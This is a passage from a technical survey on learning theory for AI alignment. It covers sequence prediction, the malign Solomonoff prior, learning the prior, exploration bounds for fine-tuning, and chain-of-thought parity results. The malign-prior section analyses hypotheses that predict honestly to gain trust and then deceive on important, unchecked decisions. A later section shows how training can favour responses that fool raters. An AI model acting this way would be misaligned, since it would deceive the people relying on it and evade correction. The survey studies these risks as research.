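*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extends the method to patterns spread out at regular intervals, as when every third symbol repeats an earlier part of the sequence. Complexity is now the number of equations needed to determine the sequence, where each equation either gives one symbol or sets two evenly spaced subsequences equal. The predictor runs in polynomial time and again makes on the order of $m\log n$ mistakes, but Kosoy found no useful bound on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) achieves both few mistakes and low memory use by allowing only sequences that a restricted kind of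 program can build by interleaving shorter ones. It is an open problem whether richer classes of sequences require more memory.

According to Kosoy, few earlier methods efficiently predicted rich classes of deterministic sequences with strong provable bounds on mistakes. Her predictors do, but they are still far from a prior for learning goals. They don't handle actions or rewards, and the sequences cannot contain noise. If 1% of the symbols in the Fibonacci example were flipped at random, the number of pieces would rise from 29 into the thousands. In a note on the agenda written before these papers, Kosoy called the search for a frugal language "still very much open", and it remains open for anything like human feedback. She also finds it plausible that deep learning already uses a frugal universal prior, in which case pretraining may work for reasons that nobody can yet prove.

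### Hypotheses that contain agents

Even someone with unlimited computing power might have reason not to trust Solomonoff's prior. Christiano made this argument, and Xu (2020) works it out in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Some of the programs in the prior simulate entire universes. Very simple laws can produce complicated behaviour, as in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough to specify this rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a method for reading off bits. The simulated beings could work out that whatever they write in an easily specified place counts as a prediction under the prior. They could then predict our data accurately so that their program gains weight, and change their prediction when someone here relies on it for an important decision.

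Such a program might outweigh an honest one. The honest program needs bits to specify our universe and where in it to find the data, such as one person's typing. The simulated beings can save some of those bits by concentrating on data that matter to them. Xu supposes that they care about between one in a million and one in a billion versions of the prior, and one in a thousand decisions. That would save them 30 to 40 bits and multiply their program's relative weight by a billion to a trillion.

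This is compatible with the bound on mistakes. If the program with the beings is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour and keeps them as long as both predict correctly. One wrong prediction eliminates it, but the beings choose when to make that prediction. If the decision based on it is irreversible, the program is eliminated too late, and if nobody ever learns the right answer, it is never eliminated.

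In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth objected that, with enough data, no such program can keep its influence in a computable world. This guarantee fails only where the world contains the predictor or reacts to its predictions, and Solomonoff induction was already known to handle those cases badly. Christiano replied that the beings could wait for important decisions that get no feedback. He agreed that the problem disappears if every important decision gets feedback in time to recover from a mistake, and thought it unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

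Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then deviates need not be longer than one that is always honest, because the deviation follows from the beings' own reasoning and doesn't have to be written into the program. Groups of beings with different aims might cancel out one another's influence, though the simplest group could have most of the weight. Another reviewer pointed out that the argument depends on the number of such universes relative to the number of people who use the prior for decisions, and that Xu's post estimates neither.

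Penalising slow programs may not help much. The speed prior that Xu discusses penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time, so even $10^{60}$ steps adds only about 200 bits. Kosoy thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations of its own observations, since it could reason about such beings without simulating them. She proposes stating hypotheses about the world itself instead of about what the AI observes, which removes the bits needed to locate the observer. Christiano doubts that this is enough. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, still has many reservations about the argument but takes it more seriously than before, because Solomonoff induction does not model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts.

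The argument is weak as a forecast about real systems, because it relies on guesses about other universes and on a predictor that nobody can build. But part of it doesn't depend on simulated beings. A simplicity prior will permanently favour a hypothesis that is simpler than the truth and wrong only where nobody checks, and for the same reason it may favour a degenerate account of what someone wants.

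### Letting people supply the prior

Christiano's more practical worry is that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a prior that differs from people's, so the network needs more data and generalizes in ways people would not endorse. This is more than an inconvenience because it may slow down some AI systems more than others. A system meant to serve people has to answer the questions on which the prior is worst, such as what people would want in unfamiliar circumstances. It would be at a disadvantage compared with a system with a simple goal, which may never have to answer them.

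His proposed solution, called *learning the prior*, is to use people's own judgements of what is plausible. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. "Huskies look like wolves" and "a husky is any dog on snow" both fit the labels, and a network might learn either. A person would reject the second immediately. The method makes use of this in two steps:

1. Search for a text $z$ of background knowledge. People judge how plausible $z$ is, $P_H(z)$, and how likely each label $y_i$ would be for its input $x_i$ if $z$ were true. The search looks for the text with the highest
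$$\ln P_H(z)+\sum_i\ln P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$
2. Have people answer some of the new questions with the help of $z$, and train a network to imitate their answers.

The network now only has to predict human judgements on questions like those it trained on, and people can check a random sample, so its own prior no longer determines what counts as a husky.

If people consider one text a million times as plausible as another and both fit the labels equally well, the first scores 13.8 points higher. About three labels would cancel that lead if people gave each a probability of 1% under the first text and 99% under the second. Labels can therefore still correct people's prior, but only if some of the collected labels are more likely under one text than under the other.

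*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains a simplified version of the idea, which aims to produce answers like those of a person who had learned from all the model's data. It describes the idea as more a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* likewise treats it as instructive but not a complete plan.

One obstacle is that, to match a large network, $z$ might have to contain most of what the network would learn, which is more than anyone could read. People would need AI assistants to help them judge it. A search for texts that people find plausible will also turn up persuasive falsehoods. Finally, the most accurate $z$ may use concepts that people do not have. *Eliciting latent knowledge* raises this objection to having people adopt the best predictive model.

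The method also needs a great many human judgements, since people have to rate every candidate text as well as label examples. A pretrained language model could supply most of these ratings. But the prior would then be the model's prediction of what people find plausible, and people would have to check that prediction on the kinds of text the search produces.

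## Finding a rare good response with the help of a pretrained model

A pretrained language model is also a prior, but over responses instead of rules. Before anyone gives feedback, it makes some responses to a prompt likely and others practically impossible. Training on feedback only has to pick out the responses people want if they are among the likely ones, but has to find them first if the model almost never produces them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) works out how many labels and how much computing time this search takes.

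### The base model as a prior

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward $r^\star(x,y)$, here between 0 and 1, is the average label that the response would get from raters or from an automatic checker. Training looks for a new model $\pi$ with a high value of

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[r^\star(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

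The KL divergence measures how far the new model's responses have moved away from those of the base model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^\star(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This looks like Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. At $\beta=0.05$, the probability of a response with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0, is $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times what it was under the base model.

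The *coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which the best model raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. Suppose every response to a prompt is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0, and the base model gives a good one with probability $p$. The coefficient is then about $1/p$, as long as $p$ is well above $e^{-1/\beta}$. Because $p$ is the total probability of all good responses, coverage can be good even if each particular wording is extremely improbable. The table shows what ideal training achieves at $\beta=0.05$.

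| Chance of a good response from the base model | Coverage coefficient | Chance after ideal training | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.50 |
| 1 in a million | 998,000 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a billion | 327 million | 33% | 0.02 |
| 1 in a trillion | 485 million | 0.05% | 0.00002 |

The objective therefore limits what training can do with a weak base model, even with unlimited labels and computing time. If the base model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a good response, the penalty for regularly producing good responses outweighs the reward. Developers can choose a smaller $\beta$, but this also lets the model move further from the base model wherever the labels are wrong.

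### Searching for a hidden response

Foster and colleagues count labels and samples separately. They describe access to the model as a *sampling oracle*. In each request, the learner submits a prompt and receives one response $y$, together with a list $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ numerical features. In the weak version, the response comes from the base model. In the strong version, the learner also chooses a vector $\theta$ and receives a response from the steered model

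$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}.$$

Steering a model this way roughly corresponds to retraining only its last layer. Foster and colleagues assume that the best model is one of these steered models, for some unknown vector $\theta^\star$.

Their lower bound applies even to the strong version. Suppose a learner comes within 1/4 of the best value of the objective with probability at least 3/4, on every problem whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$. Then either it needs at least an eighth as many labels as there are possible responses, or the number of samples it needs is at least of order

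$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C\right\}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$ and $d=8{,}000$, the first two terms both equal $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 samples if the coefficient can be as high as 1,000, and on the order of 22,000 if it can be 22,000 or more.

The hard case has a single prompt. The base model nearly always answers it with the same useless response, but with probability $p$ it gives the hidden response, the only one that earns a reward. The hidden response's feature vector is a random unit vector $\theta^\star$, and all other responses have zero features. Until the hidden response appears, every sample is the same and every label is almost certainly zero, so the learner gets no hint about how to find it.

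Finding a good response that has probability $p$ under the base model takes about $1/p$ samples. Foster and colleagues set $p$ to $1/C$ or $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$, whichever is larger. A response rarer than $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$ would lose more than half of its reward to the penalty, so a learner would lose less by missing it.

Steering is no faster, because the learner does not know which direction to steer in. A random direction in 8,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.011 with $\theta^\star$, which raises or lowers the odds of the hidden response by about 25%. Averaged over all directions, steering raises the response's probability by only about 2.5%. Steering would need an overlap of 0.5 to give the response an even chance, and a random direction has less than a $10^{-434}$ chance of reaching that.

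The learner could also bypass the model and ask raters about arbitrary responses. But there are $10^{300}$ possible responses of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and each label would rule out only one.

The number of features matters a lot. With two features, three steering directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough, because one of them always has an overlap of at least 0.5 with $\theta^\star$. The formula is only a lower bound and can be far too low. At $d=4{,}000$, its first term falls to 148, but averaging over directions as before still gives about 21,000 samples.

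The bound only counts requests, so it doesn't rely on any unproved hypothesis. It applies to learners that use the model only through samples and their features. A developer could also rewrite the prompt or add a hint, and either might make the good response much more likely. Foster and colleagues warn that such bounds may be harder to prove for learners that also see the probability of each sampled response.

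### Few labels, many samples

The usual training methods require a label for every response they sample. Online DPO (direct preference optimisation), for example, fits a model to the labels so far, draws two responses from it, gets labels for both and repeats. Xie and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of labels it needs can be as large as the coverage coefficient, up to the limit of $e^{1/\beta}$. In the example, that means about 22,000 labels, almost all for the same useless response.

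Policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Foster and colleagues also class as passive, have the same weakness. They make a sampled response more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. If every response in a batch gets zero reward, the rewards do not change the model. In 64 samples for the example prompt, the chance of drawing the hidden response at least once is about 0.3%. Until it appears, the rewards contain no information about it, and a larger network or a better optimiser would not help.

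How much this matters depends on how often base models already produce good responses. Foster and colleagues cite several experiments from 2024 in which existing models had good coverage on tasks of interest. Such experiments only work when someone can recognise a good response among many, so they provide little evidence about goals that people find hard to judge.

*Active exploration* means deliberately looking for informative responses. XPO, a variant of Online DPO by Xie and colleagues, does this by adding a bonus to the training objective. It needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the objective, whatever the coverage. But the bonus makes the objective nonconvex, and Foster and colleagues knew of no way to optimise it in polynomial time.

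Their own algorithm, *SpannerSampling*, keeps the number of labels independent of coverage and runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient and the other quantities. It leaves the base model unchanged and does the extra work when generating responses:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the base model, and compute the difference $v$ between the features of the two responses in each pair.
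2. Ask for labels on a pair only if earlier labels reveal little about the direction $v$. Then move on to the next prompt.
3. After enough prompts, estimate $\theta^\star$ by least squares from all the labels so far.
4. Reweight the base model's responses by their estimated reward, but ignore the estimate wherever the pairs from step 2 leave it too uncertain.
5. Draw one response from the reweighted model and one from the base model, ask for labels on both, and return to step 3.

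The test in step 2 uses the matrix $\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum vv^\top$, where the sum runs over the pairs already labeled and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A pair passes if $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ exceeds a threshold $\nu$. Adding a pair that passes multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by at least $1+\nu^2$. Because the determinant of this $d\times d$ matrix grows only polynomially with the number of pairs, only about $d/\nu^2$ pairs can pass, up to a logarithmic factor. After that, the algorithm can draw millions more samples without asking for another label. In the hidden-response example, this step would skip every pair of useless responses.

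Step 4 uses *rejection sampling*. The algorithm draws a response from the base model, keeps it with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{estimated reward}/\beta}$, and otherwise draws another. If it relied on uncertain reward estimates, a single error could make it search for responses far rarer than any it needs.

Ignoring logarithms, the guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{labels}\approx\frac{d^2}{\beta\min(\varepsilon,\beta)},\qquad \text{samples}\approx\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}{\beta^2}\times(\text{labels})^2.$$

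With 10 features and $\beta=\varepsilon=0.05$, this comes to about 40,000 labels. If the coverage coefficient is 100 million, Online DPO may need 100 million labels. Using comparisons instead of scores multiplies the number of labels by about 2.7.

The reduction in labels is similar to the one from a flag for hard cases in Gaikwad's model. As with the Occam bound, finding a rare target takes few extra labels but may require a long search.

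These guarantees are far from practical. In the example with 10 features, the bound on samples is about $6\times10^{19}$. With 8,000 features, the bound on labels is about 26 billion, so labelling all 22,000 samples would take far fewer labels. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on the other quantities can be improved, and they consider extending the results to ordinary, nonlinear networks perhaps the most important open question.

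The search also continues after training, because generating each response from the finished policy requires a number of base-model samples proportional to the coverage coefficient. Developers could avoid this by training a second model to imitate the responses the search finds. Foster and colleagues use such imitation in one of their proofs, but the time bound in that proof grows with the number of possible responses.

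### When raters approve of the wrong response

Foster and colleagues define the reward as the average label, so a response that raters wrongly approve of counts as good. When good responses are rare, most approved responses can be bad even if raters seldom make this mistake. Suppose one response in 22,000 is good, and raters approve of every good response and one in every 10,000 bad ones. Among 22 million samples, they will approve of about 1,000 good responses and 2,200 bad ones. Training that treats approval as the reward will make both kinds more likely, even though more than two thirds of the approved responses are bad.

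A second rater can remove nearly all the false approvals if they are random slips, but not if the bad responses are ones that fool people, because other raters will approve of them too. The search then finds responses that look good to people, like the search for plans in the guarded diamond example. Better coverage also helps. If one response in 100 were good, then at the same rate of false approvals, only about 1% of the approved responses would be bad.

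### Searching one step at a time

A good long response may be rare only because many steps must all go right. If a proof has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it produces a correct proof about once in a million attempts. But at each step, the probability of the right continuation is too low by only a factor of two.

A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues, MultiTurnSpannerSampling, makes use of this. It can return to any partial response it has already seen and try different continuations from there. It works backwards from the last step, learning for each step which continuations lead to high rewards. The number of samples then depends on the largest coefficient for any *single* step, which is 2 in the example, instead of a million for the whole response. The labels still apply only to complete responses. (Feedback on individual steps would give the learner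 more information.)

The algorithm requires that, in the best model, a simple function of a partial response's features determines how to continue it. In effect, the features have to show whether the response is on the right track. The features of a half-finished proof might show this, but those of a half-entered password would not, unless something else had already revealed which digits were right. Pretraining would have to supply such features. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because its dependence on the other quantities is much worse than for SpannerSampling.

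### Changing only the training objective

Foster and colleagues prove a conditional lower bound showing that, if its assumption holds, a better training objective than XPO's cannot make active exploration efficient without extra sampling. They call an algorithm *proper* if it requests labels only on unfiltered samples from steered models $\pi_\theta$. Online DPO and XPO are proper, as is any method that trains such a model on some objective and then requests labels on whatever it produces. The restriction applies only to exploration, so the algorithm's final output can take any form.

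SpannerSampling uses a number of labels polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability, and runs in time polynomial in $d$, $e^{1/\beta}$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. If the randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis is true, no proper algorithm can achieve both bounds.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. The puzzle has $d$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires $k$ of the variables to have specific values. The aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes one response, and there is also a useless null response. With probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, the base model gives one of the clause responses, chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise it gives the null response. The vector $\theta$ has one entry between −1 and 1 for each variable, whose sign represents true or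 false.

If $\theta$'s entries for a clause are each 1 or −1 with the right signs, steering multiplies the weight of that clause by $e^{1/\beta}$, which exactly makes up for its rarity. If one sign is wrong, the weight is lower by a factor of at least $e^{1/(\beta k)}$, which is about 148 for $\beta=0.05$ and $k=4$. A steered model therefore gives informative responses at a noticeable rate only if $\theta$ already satisfies a good share of the clauses that can be satisfied.

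To turn a proper algorithm into a puzzle solver, Foster and colleagues run it and answer every label request with zero, which is the correct label for the null response. If the algorithm ever explores with a steered model that often gives other responses, the signs of that model's $\theta$ are a decent solution to the puzzle. If it never does, the zeros are probably all correct, so its final policy must be good, and a good policy also gives a solution. Finding even a decent solution is hard, so the algorithm cannot be fast.

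SpannerSampling avoids the difficulty by sampling from the base model, discarding null responses and requesting labels for the rest. At $\beta=0.05$ this takes about 485 million samples per informative response, but few labels. A proper algorithm can also examine any number of samples, but it must send a fresh, unfiltered sample to the raters. Developers can discard uninformative responses before asking people to judge them, so they have little reason to worry about the theorem even if its assumption holds.

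### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

The theorem on proper algorithms relied on a hypothesis that is now known to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a different hypothesis, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions of the form "at least one of these three". Trying every choice for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the hypothesis, better algorithms might reduce the exponent by a constant factor but could not make it a vanishing fraction of $n$.

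Foster and colleagues assumed a randomised version, which states that no randomised algorithm running in time $2^{o(n)}$ on formulas with $n$ clauses can accept each satisfiable formula with probability at least 1/2 while never accepting an unsatisfiable one.

The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 refute both versions, and they even count the satisfying assignments. According to Brunner and colleagues, both take time

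$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

According to Anthropic, Claude found the core of the company's algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's proof comes with a version for the proof checker Lean. Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still subexponential.

The exponent falls very slowly as a fraction of $n$. If we ignore the constant, it is still about $0.66n$ for a formula with $2^{100}$ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search for formulas below a certain size. That limit is $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses for the faster version in an appendix, and Szeider puts it at $2^{10^{10}}$ variables for the version in the main text.

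In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) studies how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover point in the original analysis was about $2^{33858}$ clauses. Majdoddin lowers it to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general formulas, Majdoddin also shows that a broad class of algorithms built on the same recursion cannot help below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so usable algorithms would need a substantially different idea.

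### Restoring the theorem with a weaker assumption

The theorem on proper algorithms may still be true, and its proof requires a much weaker hypothesis than the one Foster and colleagues assumed. Following the running time through the proof shows this.

A known polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with $n$ clauses into a constraint problem in which either nearly all constraints can be satisfied or only a small fraction. Foster and colleagues rewrite this as a puzzle of the kind above, and then widen the gap by joining clauses in groups of about $\log n$. This leaves $2^{O(\log^2 n)}$ clauses, each involving about $\log n$ variables. The proof then sets $\beta$ to about $1/\log^3 n$. A proper algorithm with a running time polynomial in $e^{1/\beta}$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in randomised time

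$$2^{O(\log^3 n)}.$$

This is *quasi-polynomial* time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than any known algorithm for 3-SAT. For a million clauses, ignoring constants, this is about $2^{7900}$ steps, compared with around $2^{970{,}000}$ for the new algorithms. So the theorem holds if no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time. This version follows from Foster and colleagues' argument, though they do not state it.

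The randomised form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not refute, rules out time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, and this is more than enough to restore the theorem. If that hypothesis fails, one replacement that Brunner and colleagues consider is that satisfiability takes at least $2^{n^c}$ time for some constant $c>0$, however small. A randomised version of this would also restore the theorem. P ≠ NP would not be enough for this proof, because it does not rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms for 3-SAT.

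The bound for the hidden response does not depend on any of these hypotheses. It still applies if the learner discards useless responses, because the learner has to draw them first. If a person demonstrates the hidden response by writing it out, the learner can skip the 22,000 samples, but this works only if people can produce a good response themselves. If they can only recognise one, the model has to find it, and the number of samples needed depends on how often the base model already produces it.

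## Parity again, with worked steps in the training data

How often a base model produces a good response depends on its pretraining data, and parity shows how much this can matter. When a parity rule depends on many hidden features, statistical query (SQ) methods need an enormous number of queries to find them from answers alone. The same rule becomes easy to learn if the training data also include the steps for working out each answer.

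### One hard step or eight easy ones

Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of eight hidden features are present, and 0 otherwise. A worked solution goes through the features in a fixed order and records, after each one, whether the number present so far is odd (1) or even (0).

| Hidden feature | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (1) or absent (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
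| Count so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recorded step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is the answer. Each earlier step is much easier to learn, because it depends only on the step before it and one new feature.

If the eight features are now hidden among 1,000, a learner that sees only final answers has to find all eight at once, among $2.4\times10^{19}$ possible sets. With worked solutions, the learner can look for the feature that matches the first step, then for the feature that explains the change between the first step and the second, and so on. It has 7,972 candidates to check in all, and 20 worked solutions are enough to eliminate all the wrong ones with 99% confidence. With final answers alone, 72 examples would be enough to determine the set. The steps reduce the number of examples by a factor of less than four, but they shorten an exhaustive search by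 a factor of about $3\times10^{15}$.

Worked solutions can also skip steps, but the remaining steps then take longer to learn. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) introduces *length complexity*, the number of intermediate steps a learner needs to see, and proves that it trades off against computing time. If each step covers $k$ new features, a parity of $n$ features takes about $n/k$ steps, but the time SQ algorithms need to learn each step grows exponentially with $k$. The table applies this to the example.

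| New features per step | Steps | Sets of features to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7,972 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 2 | 82 billion |
| 8 | 1 | $2.4\times10^{19}$ |

### Theorems about next-token predictors

A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word, or symbol) at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. When it trains on a worked solution, each step is first a label to predict and then an input for predicting later steps. Researchers call such a series of written steps a *chain of thought*.

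Malach studies a very simple model, a linear predictor, which chooses each token by a weighted sum of the earlier ones. It cannot compute even the parity of two features in a single step, but Malach shows that with suitable worked solutions in the training data, linear predictors can efficiently learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. For parities of $n$ features, about $\log n$ intermediate tokens are enough if they record more elaborate quantities than a running parity.

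*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between needing fewer examples and needing less computing time. It assumes that one fixed predictor produces every step. If there are $|F|$ possible predictors, there are at most $|F|$ possible rules from input to final answer, however long the chain. About $\ln|F|$ examples are therefore enough, whether or not the training data includes the steps.

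For linear predictors that look at the last $d$ bits, this comes to about $d^2$ examples. If the examples include the steps, linear programming finds a predictor that fits them in polynomial time. If they include only the answers, no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, can reliably beat guessing by any fixed margin. This second result assumes that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, which follows from any of several cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of inverting RSA encryption.

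Worked steps can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For some infinite classes of predictors, this number grows in proportion to the length of the chain when learning from answers alone, but at most logarithmically when the steps are included. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies this dependence further, as does *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), which uses a stricter standard that counts the whole output as wrong if any token is wrong.

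These results show which data make learning possible, but not whether gradient descent on a transformer succeeds. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that it can succeed for a simplified one-layer transformer. The worked steps form a tree. For eight hidden features, four steps compute the parities of pairs, two more combine those parities, and the last computes the answer. With slightly more than $d^2$ examples of $d$ bits each, a single gradient update is enough. During training, the model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, a method called *teacher forcing*.

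The network's design includes part of the solution. A fixed function multiplies two bits, so the network only has to learn which two to combine. The lower bound for training on answers alone also assumes that the gradient errors take the least helpful form.

The experiments agree with the theory. Kim and Suzuki trained the model on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits. With 32 hidden features, the model never did better than chance when trained on final answers alone, but it solved the problem when trained on worked steps with teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, it failed because early mistakes spoiled later steps. It succeeded again when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were working.

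### When only a few examples have steps

All these theorems assume that every example comes with its steps, which is not true of ordinary text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) tested a mixture of examples with and without steps. This experiment comes closest to testing whether pretraining removes the lower bounds.

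Each of their examples lists $d$ random bits, all of which count towards the parity. With probability $p$, the example continues with the running parities and ends with the answer. Otherwise it gives only the answer. They first trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token, then switched to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One version of the reward checked only the final answer.

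With 50 bits and worked solutions in 25% of the examples, the model's preferred response was still no more accurate than chance after pretraining on millions of sequences. After the switch, accuracy rose to 100% within relatively few further sequences, and the responses grew from one token to 50.

The model had in fact learned to write correct worked solutions during pretraining, but it did not use this ability often enough. It reproduced the mixture in its data: a quarter of its sampled responses were correct worked solutions, and the rest were guesses, half of them right. That gives an accuracy of 62.5% for sampled responses. But Tsilivis and colleagues also tested *greedy decoding*, which always takes the likeliest next token. After a first token equal to the first bit, the response may be a worked solution, with probability $p$, or a guess that happens to have the same value, with probability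 $(1-p)/2$. The model therefore stops after one token unless

$$p>\frac{1-p}{2},\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac13.$$

The transformers switched from chance to perfect accuracy at about this share.

Reinforcement learning raises the share. A worked solution earns the reward every time and a guess earns it half the time, so if the model trains only on its rewarded responses, each round doubles the odds of a worked solution:

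$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}}=2\cdot\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}.$$

One round is enough to get from 25% to above one third. Four rounds are needed from 5%, and only 19 from one in a million.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning finds the parity in a number of training steps polynomial in $d$, as long as $p$ does not shrink exponentially with $d$. The theorem uses a reward that checks any written steps as well as the final answer, and the evidence for rewards on final answers alone is experimental.

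Pretraining still takes a lot of compute when worked solutions are rare. If they make up one in a million sequences, the model has to go through a million sequences for each one it sees. The share was much higher in the experiments, but lowering it still increased the pretraining needed. With $p=10\%$, reinforcement learning succeeded in most settings after 20,000 pretraining steps. With 5%, it was unreliable at that point and succeeded more often after 50,000.

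Multiplication gave similar results. With five-digit numbers and worked solutions for 25% of the training problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved greedy accuracy, which had stayed near zero in pretraining. With seven-digit numbers and worked solutions for 10%, it failed in all three runs because the model had not learned the method in pretraining from about 81,000 worked solutions among 808,000 problems.

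### When no example has steps

If $p$ is zero, doubling the odds leaves them at zero. The model gives one-token guesses, and rewarding a guess provides only the correct answer, which was already in the training data. The model could produce a worked solution by chance, but a random string of 50 steps is entirely correct only about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Even then, a reward on final answers could not identify the correct string, because about half of the wrong strings also end in the right answer. The learner therefore faces the original parity problem again, and the SQ bound applies in full.

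This case is hard to test on a real language model, because its pretraining data almost certainly included worked solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. When 5% of the examples had worked solutions, reinforcement learning quickly matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, then exceeded it. With 1%, reinforcement learning still produced gains from almost every starting point. With none, it succeeded from only two starting points, and responses did not get longer. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute these two successes to the model's pretraining.

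### Training on a different distribution

Worked solutions change the training data but not the task developers test the model on. In 2026, Marko Medvedev and colleagues introduced *positive distribution shift* as a general term for this kind of change. Such a shift makes a hard target learnable, and success on the new training distribution guarantees success on the original one.

The simplest shifts change only the inputs. For example, a learner could find the ten features of the earlier approval rule from answers where each feature is rare, then apply the rule to answers where the features are balanced.

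In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) start training with full worked solutions, then shift the training data by dropping the steps one at a time until the model no longer needs to write them. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way ends up computing a sparse parity directly, although this is computationally hard to learn from answers alone. So a network can represent a rule that it could not have found without the steps.

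However, in experiments on tasks such as adding a series of numbers modulo $n$, models often became less accurate on inputs from a different distribution as they wrote fewer steps. They seem to learn shortcuts that work on the training inputs but generalise less well than the written procedure.

### Correct steps from different writers

Developers usually pool worked solutions from many sources. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that pooling them can make learning hard again, even if every step is correct and all the writers agree on every answer.

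Suppose the writers in their main construction were raters. Ruth approves an answer only if it meets every requirement on her list. Omar approves an answer if any of the sufficient grounds on his list applies, and the two lists always give the same verdict. Ruth explains only her verdicts on acceptable answers, so every line of her explanations reads "met". Omar explains only his verdicts on unacceptable answers, so every line of his reads "does not apply". The explanations are correct but add nothing to the verdict. If the rule is hard to learn from verdicts, it is just as hard to learn from these explanations, even for a learner that knows who wrote each one.

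A learner can easily offer two explanations for a new answer, one in each style, and one of them will be right, but it is hard to know which. The result therefore shows that good coverage does not ensure accuracy, since a model can put high probability on a correct response even when no fast algorithm can learn to select it.

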